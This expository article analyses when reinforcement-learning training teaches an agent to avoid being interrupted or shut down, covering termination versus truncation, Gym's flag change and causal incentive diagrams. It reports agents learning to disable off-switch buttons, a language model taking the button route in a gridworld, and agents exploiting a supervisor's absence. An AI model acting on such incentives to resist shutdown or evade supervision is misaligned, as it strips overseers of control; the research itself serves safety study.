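# Exogenous and behavior-contingent interruption: when training teaches an agent to avoid being cut off

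## How reinforcement learning treats the end of an episode

Reinforcement learning is a class of methods for training a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives numerical rewards, and a learning algorithm adjusts it so that later attempts earn more reward. Many attempts end early because a time limit runs out, a machine fails, or a supervisor or automatic rule halts the agent for something it did. Here, "interruption" means any event that ends an attempt before the agent has finished.

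People who work on AI safety care about interruptions because someone has to be able to switch AI systems off, and an agent that had learned in training to keep itself running would be harder to switch off. Whether ordinary training teaches an agent to do this depends on how the learning algorithm handles an episode that ended early.

### A delivery cart

A cart in a warehouse starts at a loading bay with one parcel, which it has to drop down a chute. Two aisles lead to the chute. The short one takes three moves and passes a guard's desk, while the long one takes five and avoids it. The cart earns a reward of 1 on the move that delivers the parcel and 0 on every other move.

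At each step the cart chooses an action, which here is a move in some direction. The state is the full condition of the environment at that step, including where the cart is, how many steps have passed, and whether a wire in the motor is about to break. The observation is the part of the state that reaches the agent, perhaps only the cart's position. It can leave out information the agent needs to choose well. Kevin Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a maze in which the same view of a door could come from many places, each of which calls for a different action. Much of the theory assumes that the agent observes the whole state. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, usually a set of probabilities, such as 50% for the short aisle in the loading bay and 50% for the long one.

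An episode is one run from a starting state to an ending. In the theory, it ends when the agent enters a terminal state, which leads only back to itself and gives no further reward. Some tasks have no such state and could go on forever. In others the length is fixed and known in advance, which makes them finite-horizon problems. Usually the length varies, and the agent may influence it. *Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of conversations with a chatbot, whose length depends partly on the chatbot's decisions and partly on the user's replies.

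The return adds up the rewards from a given step onward, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a delivery by the short aisle gives a return of 0.9² = 0.81, because the reward arrives on the third move. The long aisle gives 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. Discounting keeps the return finite in tasks that never end, and it favors quick solutions.

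The standard discounted objective can also be read as including a constant risk of being cut off, which the agent's actions don't affect. A discount factor of γ has the same effect on expected reward as a chance of 1 − γ, at every step, that the whole interaction stops. If the cart had a 10% chance of stopping for good after each move, it would still be running for the third move with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which is also the weight that γ = 0.9 gives to the reward for that move. A discount factor of 0.95 corresponds to a lifetime of around 20 steps, or two seconds if each step lasts a tenth of a second.

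The value function, written V(s), is the average return the agent gets if it starts in state s and follows its policy from there. If a cart always takes the short aisle, the value is 0.81 at the loading bay, 0.9 at the square beside the guard's desk, and 1 at the last square before the chute.

### Two ways of learning from reward

A policy-gradient method changes the policy directly. The policy contains adjustable numbers θ, which in a neural network are the connection weights. For each action the agent took, the algorithm compares the return that followed with a baseline and shifts θ a little:

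θ ← θ + η · (G − b(s)) · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the policy's probability of taking action a in state s, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction of change in θ that raises this probability fastest. G is the return from that step onward, b(s) is the baseline, and η is a small step size. (The full formula for discounted returns also weights each step by a power of γ.) The update makes an action more likely if the return that follows it is above the baseline, and less likely if the return is below.

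Suppose the cart takes each aisle half the time. Its average return is then about 0.73, which is the value of the loading bay and a natural choice of baseline there. A trip down the short aisle returns about 0.08 more than the baseline and a trip down the long aisle about 0.08 less, so over many episodes the policy shifts toward the short aisle. The rule reinforces whatever raises the return relative to the baseline and has no term for speed, parcels or guards.

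The baseline can be any quantity that does not depend on the action. The probabilities of all the actions in a state must add up to 1, so the effects of subtracting the same baseline for every action cancel out on average. The average update stays the same, and the individual updates become less noisy.

REINFORCE, the simplest algorithm in this family, updates the policy after the episode ends, using the sum of the rewards the agent received. If something cuts the episode short, the sum includes only the rewards received before the interruption.

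A value-based learner works differently: it estimates how good states or actions are and then picks the actions that look best. It does not have to wait for the end of the episode. After each step, which brings a reward r and a new state s′, it moves its estimate for the old state toward a target:

V(s) ← V(s) + η · [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The target is r + γV(s′), the reward just received plus the learner's discounted estimate of future reward. Using this estimate in place of reward the learner has not observed is called bootstrapping.

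In the cart example, value spreads backward from the chute over repeated trips. Every estimate starts at 0, the cart always takes the short aisle, and η is 1, so each estimate moves straight to its target. The first delivery raises the estimate for the last square before the chute to 1. On the second trip, the estimate for the square beside the desk rises to 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, although that move earns no reward. On the third trip, the estimate for the loading bay rises to 0.81. Q-learning, the best-known method of this type, spreads value the same way, but it keeps a separate estimate for each action in each state and uses the highest estimate available in the next state as its guess about future reward.

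Complete returns are unbiased but noisy, since each one adds up the effects of many chance events. Bootstrapped targets vary less and are available immediately, but an error in one value estimate spreads to the estimates built on it. Many algorithms combine the two. Actor-critic methods, for example, adjust a policy by policy gradient and use a learned value function to fill in or correct the returns. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), one of the most widely used algorithms, also relies on such value estimates. The question of what to bootstrap from therefore arises in both value-based and policy-gradient methods.

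### Two targets for the last step

When an episode stops, a bootstrapping learner can treat the ending as final and count future reward as zero, which is called termination. It can also treat the ending as an arbitrary stop and fill in an estimate of the reward that would have followed, which is called truncation. Suppose the cart has just rolled from the desk to the last square before the chute when something halts it. The move gave no reward, and the learner estimates the future reward from the last square as 1.

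| How the learner records the ending | Target for the last step | Target in the cart's case |
|---|---|---|
| Termination | r | 0 |
| Truncation | r + γV(s′) | 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 |

The cart did the same thing in both rows, but the estimate for the desk square stays at 0.9 under truncation and falls under termination. With a step size of one half, a single terminated episode would cut it to 0.45.

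Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) formally analyzed this choice in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*. They considered tasks that have no natural time limit but that researchers cut into short episodes so that the agent meets a wider range of situations. For these tasks, they prescribed a target of r when the environment itself ends the episode and r + γV(s′) at every other step, including timeouts. They also prescribed the second target when anything else outside the environment stops the episode. For longer returns, the target is the sum of the rewards observed before the cut plus the discounted value of the state in which the cut came. They called it a common mistake to treat a training time limit as a real ending.

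Treating a time limit as a termination is a mistake only if the limit is not part of the task. Where the task itself lasts a fixed time, Pardo and colleagues used the reward r alone as the learning target at every ending, and argued that the agent should then receive the remaining time as part of its input. Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Gymnasium*, illustrate the difference with a race over a set number of laps. If crossing the line counts as a termination, a car may finish on a course that would put it into the wall a moment later, because nothing after the line affects its return. If crossing the line counts as a truncation, training rewards the car for driving as though the race continued, which slows it somewhat before the line but leaves it in better shape afterward. The right target depends on what the designer decides the agent's task is.

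Sources also differ on where the boundary between termination and truncation lies. Towers and colleagues describe termination as depending on the state the agent has reached, and truncation as depending on time. The Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits*, a tutorial for the same software, defines truncation as any stop imposed from outside the formal definition of the task. Its examples include a robot going out of bounds, which happens because of how the robot drives. The label "truncation" determines how the learner counts future reward, but the agent may still have been able to avoid the stop by behaving differently.

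### From one flag to two

For years, the field's most popular software hid this choice from its users. OpenAI's Gym, a library released in 2016, gave researchers a standard way to connect learning algorithms to simulated environments. After each action, the environment's "step" function returned an observation, a reward, a true-or-false flag named "done", and extra information.

Programmers confused two meanings of "done". In the Q-learning formula that *Reinforcement Learning* gives, it means that the next state is terminal, in which case a factor of (1 − done) sets the estimated future reward to zero. In Gym, it meant only that the environment needed a reset, and a timeout set the flag just as success or failure did. A programmer who used Gym's flag in the formula therefore treated every timeout as a termination. Gym reported the difference in an entry in the extra information, but many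 programmers never looked there. Written descriptions of the algorithms were little help because they often leave the factor out for brevity.

The Farama Foundation's *Gym Release Notes* record the fix. Version 0.25.0 (July 13, 2022) allowed the step function to return five items, with separate flags for termination and truncation, and version 0.26.0 (September 6, 2022) made this the default. The July notes stated that most deep reinforcement learning implementations were incorrect on this point. The published evidence for this broad claim is limited but suggestive. In a later post about the change, the Farama Foundation reported checking the top four Google results for "DQN tutorial" in July 2022. A DQN, or deep Q-network, is Q-learning with a neural network. Only the tutorial from Google's TensorFlow Agents library handled the two endings correctly.

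The developers chose the change that broke old programs after considering others that would have let them keep running. They could have kept a single flag and encoded the extra information in it, as a special true-or-false value or as an integer. Old code would then have kept running without an error and without using the new information, so nothing would have prompted anyone to correct it. They could also have followed TensorFlow Agents, whose step function returns a discount factor in place of "done". This had the same drawback, and it would have put part of the learning method inside software meant to describe only environments.

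Gymnasium, the maintained successor to Gym, kept the two flags. It belongs to the Farama Foundation, a nonprofit announced in October 2022 to look after open-source reinforcement learning software. The Farama Foundation's *Gym Migration Guide* calls the split the most important change for training algorithms. A program should now start a new episode when either flag is true, but drop the estimated future only when "terminated" is true:

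target = r + γ · (1 − terminated) · V(s′)

Both flags can be true at once, for instance when the cart delivers its parcel on the last step the time limit allows. The formula then gives r alone, which is correct because the task is over.

### The claim to be tested

Three cases will serve as tests, and the cart can meet all of them:

- **Fixed time limit:** a scheduler resets the cart after 20 moves, wherever it is.
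- **Random crash:** the computer that runs the cart fails with the same small probability at every step, in either aisle.
- **State-dependent interruption:** the guard sometimes switches off carts that pass the desk, and the cart can stay out of reach by taking the long aisle.

The claim is that training creates pressure to avoid interruption only if the agent's behavior affects whether the interruption happens. "Pressure" here means that the learning updates systematically favor actions that prevent or delay the interruption. The agent needs no concept of being switched off. A cart that drifts toward the long aisle because trips past the desk have brought lower returns is already under such pressure. Even when behavior does affect whether an interruption happens, training may create no pressure to avoid it.

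## What makes an interruption exogenous or behavior-contingent

An interruption is exogenous if its timing has the same distribution whatever the agent does, and behavior-contingent if its timing or probability depends on what the agent does. The distinction is causal, and an experiment can settle which kind an interruption is by changing the agent's behavior, holding everything else fixed, and checking whether the distribution of the interruption time changes.

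Let T be the step at which the interruption comes, or would have come had the agent not finished first. The notation do(π) means that an experimenter makes the agent follow policy π. The interruption is exogenous if

P(T = t | do(π)) = P(T = t | do(π′))

for every step t and every two policies π and π′ that the agent could follow.

The experimenter has to set the policy because records of past trips can be misleading. Suppose the warehouse sends its cart down the long aisle on Mondays, when the power fails most often. The records will show more power failures on long-aisle trips, but sending the cart down the short aisle on a Monday would not keep the power on.

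If a scheduler resets the cart after 20 moves, T is 20 under every policy. If the cart's computer has a 1% chance of failing after each move, the chance that it fails after move t is 0.99^(t−1) × 0.01 in either aisle. Both interruptions are exogenous. If instead the guard switches off half the carts that reach the desk, T is 1 with probability one half in the short aisle, while in the long aisle the guard never stops a cart. This interruption is behavior-contingent. It is also state-dependent, because it happens only at the desk, which the cart can avoid.

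Reinforcement learning researchers use "exogenous" in this sense for parts of the environment. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) gives the exogenous input its own transition rule, P(ξ′ | ξ), which doesn't depend on the agent's action. *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) proves that a learner can ignore such variables without losing the best policy, as long as their effect on reward adds to the agent's own. Interruptions don't meet that condition, because the reward lost in a crash depends on how much the agent still had left to earn. An exogenous interruption can therefore change which policy is best, even though the agent's actions don't affect the interruption.

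Elliott Thornley uses a similar setup in his work on the shutdown problem, which is how to design useful agents that let people switch them off. Thorstad (2026) describes the setup in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. If the agent leaves its shutdown button alone, the button gets pressed with probability g. The agent can instead act to lower that probability to f or raise it to h. If f, g and h were equal, the interruption would be exogenous.

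Thornley proves, under six assumptions about preferences and planning, that an agent reliably prevents the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen without a press. If it prefers what it expects to happen after a press, it reliably presses the button itself. An agent that can influence an interruption can therefore have reason to seek it or to avoid it. One assumption is that the agent cares only about the results of tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself. Without that assumption, an agent could prefer to keep running and still leave the button alone. The theorem concerns agents that already have settled preferences, so it doesn't establish what training would produce.

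### Randomness, foresight and outside triggers

A random interruption is still behavior-contingent if the agent's actions determine whether it can happen. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) describes a small grid in which an agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point per step. The path to the goal runs through a cell that half the time freezes the agent until the episode ends at 100 steps. A button off the direct path disables the freezing. The direct route takes 8 steps, and the route over the button takes 12. An agent that skips the button averages (42 − 100)/2 = −29 points, while one that presses it always gets 38.

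Leike and colleagues trained two algorithms on this grid. A2C, an actor-critic method, learned to press the button. Rainbow, an extension of DQN, did not, but this result depended on its updates using the action that the interruption forced on the agent rather than the one the agent had chosen. Both algorithms had the same influence over the interruption, so the ability to influence an interruption doesn't by itself guarantee that an agent will learn to avoid it.

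An agent can also exploit this kind of influence by planning. In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, Gallego (2026) gave Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 a description of the same grid and a fixed prompt, with no training on the task. The model took the 12-step route over the button. Google's Gemini 3 Flash pressed the button less often.

Whether an agent can predict an interruption is separate from whether it can influence one. A cart with a countdown timer can predict exactly when the scheduler will reset it but can't postpone the reset. A cart that observes only its own position may have no information that a guard exists, yet it can still learn to take the long aisle from its returns alone.

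An interruption that comes from outside the agent can still be behavior-contingent. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse for a reward of 0.6 or carry boxes in from outside for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and when the robot is out in the rain, a person shuts it down and carries it inside. The robot doesn't influence the weather or the person's rule, but it gets shut down only if it goes outside, so the interruptions give it a reason to stay in and sort boxes. An expert's emergency stop, as in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), is also behavior-contingent when the expert reacts to what the robot is doing.

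A single action can make otherwise exogenous interruptions behavior-contingent. In *Enter the Matrix* (2017), a simulated person walks a fixed route through a grid and touches a red button on the way, which takes the agent off its task for a while. The agent's ordinary movements don't change the person's route, but the agent can stop the button from working by using a "disable" action in the button's cell.

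*Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues, 2022) uses "exogenous" differently from this report. Its "exogenous termination" comes from an observer outside the environment who may stop the agent. The observer becomes more likely to do so as the agent's bad conduct accumulates, so the interruption is behavior-contingent in the sense used here.

### Control incentives and response incentives

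A causal influence diagram shows a decision problem as nodes joined by arrows from causes to effects. The nodes represent the agent's decision, the reward (or "utility"), and the other variables that matter. An arrow into the decision means that the agent knows that variable's value when it chooses. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) used these diagrams to work out which variables an agent has a reason to influence and which it has a reason to take into account.

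An instrumental control incentive is a reason to influence a variable because doing so raises reward. A diagram allows one on a variable X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to reward:

decision → X → reward

The exact definition compares two expected rewards. Let X_d be the value that X would take if the agent chose d. There is a control incentive on X if, under every optimal policy, some choice d gives

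E[U_{X_d} | o] ≠ E[U | o]

Here o is what the agent observes and U is its reward under the policy. U_{X_d} is the reward it would get if d changed only X and whatever follows from X.

If the guard stops every cart that passes, the best policy is to take the long aisle, for a return of about 0.66. Let X be whether the guard switches the cart off, and let d be the short aisle. U_{X_d} is the return of a cart that takes the long aisle but is switched off anyway, as if it had passed the desk. That return is 0 rather than 0.66, so there is a control incentive on X. Now let X be the time when the computer crashes. The choice of aisle doesn't affect X, so U_{X_d} equals the original return and there is no control incentive on X.

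The cart would earn more if it could prevent crashes. Everitt and colleagues call this "value of control", the gain from being able to set a variable directly, whether or not the agent has any means of doing so. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a chess program, which would gain if its opponent resigned immediately but may have no way to make that happen.

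A response incentive is a reason to let the decision depend on a variable. It exists if every optimal policy responds to the variable, so that changing the variable would, in some circumstances, change the choice. In the diagram, a path must run from the variable to the decision, and the information it carries to the agent must be useful for earning reward. Carey and colleagues give the example of a lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online. The lecturer can't control the number of graduate students in the class but can take it into account, so the lecturer has a response incentive for that number but no control incentive. Illness among the students also affects attendance, but the lecturer has neither incentive for it because the lecturer can't control it or know about it in advance.

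For the cart's fixed time limit, an arrow runs from the limit to reward, but none runs from the choice of aisle to the limit. If the cart is time-aware, another arrow runs from the remaining time to the choice, and a response incentive becomes possible. A random crash has the same diagram, except that the arrow into the choice exists only if something warns the cart. The guard's case contains the full path:

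choice of aisle → passing the desk → guard switches the cart off → reward

The path does not show how large the incentive is. The diagram is the same whether the guard stops one cart in a thousand or every cart. The definitions concern optimal policies, which a learner may never reach, and they cover a single decision, although choosing a whole policy can count as one. Carey and colleagues also warn about proxies, which are variables that lead to the same choices as the variable of interest. If repairs made the desk aisle slower than the other one, a cart with no incentive concerning the guard would still drive around the desk to save time.

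Causal modelers use "exogenous" in another sense, for the outside factors, including all sources of chance, that affect the variables of interest. The guard's coin toss before stopping a cart would be exogenous in this sense, even though the interruption is behavior-contingent.

### Influence and warning

An agent may or may not be able to influence an interruption, and it may or may not observe a warning. The four combinations call for different behavior:

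| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent can't influence the interruption** | No change | Preparation |
| **The agent can influence the interruption** | Blanket caution | Targeted avoidance |

When an agent's behavior doesn't change the risk of interruption, the agent has nothing to react to and gains nothing by trying to stop the interruption. A constant risk of crashes can still favor working faster in general, as discounting does.

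Preparation means adjusting to an interruption without trying to change it. A cart with four moves left on its timer should take the short aisle, because the long one takes five. Some preparation is desirable for safety. Everitt and colleagues note that designers may want an agent to have a response incentive on its shutdown button, so that the agent shuts down when someone presses it.

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, compare two methods that aim to remove an agent's incentive to influence a shutdown instruction. With utility indifference, the agent acts beforehand as though the instruction will never come, so it has no reason to prepare for shutdown and may create helper programs that can't be shut down. With causal indifference, the agent plans for both the case where the instruction comes and the case where it doesn't, but ignores its own effect on which happens. It then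 has a reason to prepare for shutdown but no reason to influence the instruction.

An agent that influences a danger but can't see it coming can be cautious all the time. Suppose the guard works on half the days, at random, and stops every passing cart on those days. A cart that can't tell which days the guard is working averages about 0.41 in the short aisle and 0.66 in the long one, so it does best to take the long aisle every day.

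If a lamp at the loading bay shows when the guard is on duty, the cart can take the long aisle on those days and the short aisle on the rest. This is targeted avoidance, and it raises the cart's average to about 0.73. Leike and colleagues observed the same pattern with a penalty instead of an interruption. Their agents could see whether a supervisor was present, and lost points for crossing a certain tile only when one was. Both A2C and Rainbow learned to take the shortcut over the tile when the supervisor was absent.

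The table also helps distinguish two meanings of "the agent's observations affect whether it is cut off." The phrase can mean that the agent uses what it observes to avoid the interruption. This is targeted avoidance, which requires both a warning and influence over the interruption. The phrase can also mean that the rule for stopping the agent takes an observation as its input. In *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), for example, a function of the observation starts the interruption when a STOP button is down. Such a rule doesn't by itself make the interruption behavior-contingent. If someone presses the button every day at noon, the observation triggers the interruption, but the agent has no influence over it.

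Orseau and Armstrong's version of the rule takes as input the whole history of actions and observations. In one of their examples, a system interrupts a robot when it detects that the robot is at the edge of a cliff. The robot's movements produce the observation that triggers the stop, so the interruption is behavior-contingent.

### Borderline cases

Suppose the scheduler resets the cart once it has radioed 500 words of status reports. A cart that sends 25 words after each move can make 20 moves, while one that sends 250 can make only two, too few to reach the chute by either aisle. The limit is behavior-contingent, but it looks exogenous if time is counted in words, because the reset always comes at word 500. The causal test therefore needs a clock that runs at the same rate whatever the agent does. Limits counted in steps usually pass this test. The time limit in Gymnasium, which Towers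 and colleagues describe, counts steps, and every action uses exactly one. A limit on a language model's output is more like the word limit, because the model can use more or fewer words on the same task.

If the cart can change the scheduler's timer from 20 moves to 200, the interruption is behavior-contingent, even if no cart has ever done so. The cart needs a working command to change the timer, but it doesn't need permission. Designers can easily overlook this influence. Leike and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning theory usually treats the agent and its environment as strictly separate, whereas a real agent is a program on a computer that is itself part of the environment. Still, learning from reward can reinforce only what the agent tries, so it can't reinforce editing the timer until the agent has done it, perhaps by accident.

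A crash is exogenous if another program on the same computer causes it. But if the cart's program stores a new map on every trip until the memory runs out, the crash is behavior-contingent, even though nobody decided to stop the cart. Many real crashes have both kinds of cause. If the chance of a crash is 1% per step, plus an additional 1% when the memory is nearly full, the cart can avoid only the additional 1%, by storing fewer maps.

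If the computer has a 1% chance of crashing after each move, a crash prevents delivery on about 2.0% of trips down the short aisle and 3.9% of trips down the long one. The crash is still exogenous, because the crash time T has the same distribution in both aisles. The cart's choice of aisle changes F, the step at which it finishes, and a crash interrupts the cart only if T comes before F. The cart therefore has a reason to take the short aisle, but taking it doesn't keep the computer running any longer.

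This difference can be hard to see in training records. *Moral reinforcement learning using actual causation* (2022) describes a similar problem with a camper and a pyromaniac. Unsafe camping ends the episode before the pyromaniac's act can be observed, which makes it look as if the camper controls the pyromaniac. Counting crashes per trip similarly makes the short aisle seem to prevent them. The hazard avoids this error because it is the crash rate per move among carts still running, which is 1% in both aisles.

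Drawing the diagram requires the same care. A single node for "a crash stops the cart before delivery" lies on a path from the choice of aisle to reward, so the diagram allows a control incentive on it. Splitting this node into one for the crash time and one for the finishing time leaves only the finishing time on such a path.

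## The argument: change in hazard times value lost

The equation for the value of an action gives the strength of an incentive, which the causal diagrams of Everitt and colleagues do not specify. The strength is how much the action changes the hazard, multiplied by how much value the learner loses if it is interrupted.

### The value of one action

Suppose an agent in state s takes action a, and an interruption may come right after it. The expected return is

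Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ[(1 − h(s,a)) · V(s′) + h(s,a) · V_cut]

The symbols have these meanings:

- Q(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterward.
- r(s,a) is the reward for the action, which the agent receives even if the interruption follows.
- h(s,a) is the hazard, the probability that the interruption comes right after the action, given that the episode has lasted until now.
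- V(s′) is the value of continuing from the next state, s′. If the next state is random, V(s′) stands for the average.
- V_cut is the value the learner assigns to being cut off. It is 0 if the learner records a termination and the interruption brings no reward or penalty of its own.
- γ is the discount factor.

Rearranging the terms separates the cost of interruption from everything else:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γV(s′) − γ · h(s,a) · (V(s′) − V_cut)

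Now compare two actions, a₁ and a₂, that bring the same reward and lead to the same next state. The first two terms cancel, which leaves

Q(s,a₁) − Q(s,a₂) = −γ · Δh · (V(s′) − V_cut)

Here Δh is h(s,a₁) − h(s,a₂), the change in hazard, and V(s′) − V_cut is the value lost.

Let V(s′) be 10, V_cut be 0 and γ be 1, and let neither action earn an immediate reward. If a₁ has a hazard of 0.3 and a₂ a hazard of 0.2, the actions are worth 7 and 8. The difference is 0.1 × 10 = 1, so the agent gains overall if it gives up less than 1 unit of reward to get the lower hazard. If both actions have a hazard of 0.3, both are worth 7. Interruptions then reduce the agent's return by 3 units on average whichever action it takes, so it has no reason to prefer either. It also has no reason to prefer either if both hazards are 0.9.

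In most real choices, the options differ in more than hazard. Without a guard, the cart's short aisle is worth 0.81 and its long aisle about 0.656, a difference of 0.154. If the guard stops a fraction h of passing carts, this reduces the expected value of the short aisle by 0.9 × h × 0.9 = 0.81h. The long aisle is better when this reduction exceeds 0.154, which means the guard stops more than 19% of passing carts. Below that rate, the cart does best to drive past the desk, even though it has a control incentive on the guard's decision.

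An action can also lower the hazard at a later step, and the benefit then enters through V(s′). In the off-switch grid of Leike and colleagues, pressing the button lowers the chance of a freeze from 0.5 to 0. An agent on the direct route ends with 42 points if it reaches the goal and −100 if it freezes, so the value lost is 142. Removing the risk raises the average score by 0.5 × 142 = 71 points, and the detour to the button lowers it by 4. The net gain of 67 equals the difference between the two routes' average scores, −29 and 38.

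If the hazard at each step is the same whatever the agent does, two actions can still differ in value because they bring different rewards or lead to different states:

Q(s,a₁) − Q(s,a₂) = r(s,a₁) − r(s,a₂) + γ(1 − h) · (V(s₁′) − V(s₂′))

The factor 1 − h works like extra discounting, but no action gains value by lowering the hazard.

When the hazard depends on behavior, so does this extra discounting. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, 2026) uses this effect deliberately, for example to train a simulated human body to walk within physical limits. The method gives each action a continuation probability α(s,a), corresponding to 1 − h(s,a), and discounts the future by γα(s,a) instead of γ. Its equation differs slightly from the one above because an action that breaks a limit also loses part of its immediate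 reward.

### The same result for a policy gradient

A policy-gradient method needs no estimate of Q, so the argument has to work for whole episodes too. Let S_t be the probability that the agent is still running when it makes the move that earns r_t:

S_t = (1 − h₀)(1 − h₁) … (1 − h_{t−1}), with S₀ = 1

If being cut off is worth 0, the expected return of a policy π is

J(π) = E[S₀r₀ + γS₁r₁ + γ²S₂r₂ + …]

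The average is over the paths the agent would follow if nothing stopped it. When the hazards depend on states and actions, changing the policy can raise J by increasing the rewards or the survival probabilities, and a policy gradient includes both effects.

If the interruption is exogenous, each S_t is a fixed number w_t that is the same for every policy. With the cart's 1% crash risk, for example, the weight on the third move is about 0.98 in either aisle. The gradient becomes

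∇J = w₀∇E[r₀] + γw₁∇E[r₁] + γ²w₂∇E[r₂] + …

Every term measures how the policy affects a reward, and no term measures how it affects survival.

We can take the weights out of the average only if the interruption time is unrelated to the rewards on offer. If power failures are more common on days with many parcels, each kind of day needs its own set of weights. The argument still holds as long as the agent can't change the weights for any kind of day.

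Individual updates do react to interruptions. Suppose again that two actions both have a hazard of 0.3 and that an attempt returns 10 if nothing interrupts it and 0 otherwise. The average return is 7, which can serve as the baseline. An interrupted attempt falls 7 short of the baseline and counts against the chosen action, while an uninterrupted one exceeds it by 3 and counts in the action's favor. The two effects cancel on average:

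0.3 × (−7) + 0.7 × 3 = 0

If the hazard of one action falls to 0.2 and the agent chooses each action half the time, the baseline rises to 7.5. The safer action then averages 0.5 above the baseline and the riskier one 0.5 below. Over many episodes, the policy shifts toward the safer action. With few episodes, chance can make one of two equally risky actions look worse, but such errors have no consistent direction.

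Robotics researchers use the survival-weighted return to teach robots to respect physical limits. *CaT* (Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues, 2024) trained a four-legged robot in simulation with PPO. Whenever the robot broke a limit, such as one on joint force, the learner counted all later reward as though the episode had ended with probability δ, although the simulation kept running. A few lines of code multiplied the rewards by 1 − δ and replaced the usual true-or-false flag for the end of an episode with δ. Larger violations raised δ, so the robot could keep more of its future reward by staying within the limits.

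A robot trained this way may still break some limits. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026), which uses the same method, explains that the best policy generally violates a limit when the extra reward exceeds the expected loss of reward from ending early. The cart does the same when it drives past a guard who rarely stops anyone.

### The warehouse robot

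Orseau and Armstrong's warehouse robot shows how the result depends on where shutdowns happen. In a simplified version, the robot chooses once a day between sorting boxes inside for a reward of 0.6 and carrying them in from outside for a reward of 1. If it is shut down, this happens before it has earned anything, so it loses that day's reward, but it starts afresh the next morning.

| When a person shuts the robot down | Value of staying in | Value of going out | Better choice |
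|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.6 | 1 | Go out |
| Half the time, but only outside | 0.6 | 0.5 | Stay in |
| Half the time, wherever the robot is | 0.3 | 0.5 | Go out |

If shutdowns happen only outside, going out raises the hazard by 0.5 and puts a reward of 1 at risk. The expected loss of 0.5 is more than the 0.4 the robot gains by carrying boxes instead of sorting them, so it stays in. If shutdowns are equally likely everywhere, the robot loses half its reward on average whatever it does, and it still goes out. It would go out at any uniform hazard below 1.

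Suppose now that people shut the robot down only when it is outside in the rain, that it rains on half the days, and that the robot can see the weather before it chooses where to work. It goes out on dry days for a reward of 1 and stays in on rainy days for 0.6, an average of 0.8. This is targeted avoidance, since the robot avoids every shutdown by giving up the more valuable work only on rainy days.

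An exogenous shutdown can also keep the robot inside. Suppose going out uses battery charge worth 0.3, which is lost even if a shutdown follows. Without shutdowns, going out is worth 0.7, more than sorting. If a person shuts the robot down half the time wherever it is, going out is worth 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 and staying in is worth 0.3. The robot stays in, as it did when shutdowns happened only outside, but its chance of a shutdown is still one half. It stays in because the battery charge it would use to go out is now less likely to lead to a reward.

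The value lost grows with the length of the future at stake. Suppose a shutdown retires the robot permanently and the robot discounts each later day by a factor of 0.9. Staying in every day is worth 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6. A trip outside risks that day's reward of 1 and a future worth 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, a total of 6.4, to gain 0.4 over sorting. The robot therefore does best to stay in if the hazard outside is above 0.4/6.4, or about 6%, compared with 40% when a shutdown lost only one day's reward.

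### Four premises

In expectation, then, training creates this kind of pressure only if the interruption is behavior-contingent. Contingency is not sufficient, however. The argument that training will teach an agent to avoid interruption has four premises:

1. The agent's action changes the hazard.
2. The learner assigns more value to continuing than to being cut off.
3. The learning update credits the loss to the action that raised the hazard.
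4. The agent sometimes tries the protective action during training.

An agent with little influence over an interruption may have little incentive to avoid it, because the incentive is the change in hazard times the value lost. If a choice changes the hazard by 0.0001 and 10 units of future reward are at stake, the change is worth 0.001, and a slight difference in task reward can outweigh it. This partly answers the objection that requiring a change in hazard rules out very little, since agents have some influence over almost any real interruption.

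The relevant hazard is the one during training, which may differ from the one the agent meets later. In *Enter the Matrix*, an agent earned 10 points for each step in its work cell and lost 1 point for each step elsewhere, over trials of 1,000 steps. When nobody pressed the red button during training, the agent learned to go straight to work and earned 9,967 points per trial. When a person began pressing the button after training, the agent's total fell to 5,655, but it never disabled the button, because doing so in training had only taken time away from work. An agent that was interrupted during training learned to disable the button first and earned 9,945.

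Being cut off may not leave an agent worse off than continuing. Leike and colleagues point out that if shutdown means a return of 0, an agent gains by preventing shutdown when it expects positive reward and by causing shutdown when it expects negative reward. Both Chane-Sane and colleagues and Milosevic and colleagues therefore assume that rewards are never negative.

Milosevic and colleagues also prove that adding a constant to the reward at every step adds that constant times a survival probability to the objective. In their walking task, the reward is 1 minus the effort the body uses. If episodes never ended early, the 1 would not affect which policy is best. When interruptions depend on behavior, the 1 rewards the agent for staying in operation. If the interruptions were exogenous, the survival probability would be the same for every policy, and the 1 would again make no difference.

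The value lost also depends on how the learner records the interruption. Under truncation, V_cut equals V(s′), so the value lost is zero. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* reports a test with a simulated lunar lander that started from a trained policy. The researchers gave no reward or penalty for interventions, so the lander should have kept its original behavior. When they recorded interventions as terminations, it instead learned to avoid them, and its rate of successful landings collapsed. The main experiments used truncation and added an explicit penalty of 1 for each intervention. Such a penalty can teach avoidance even under truncation.

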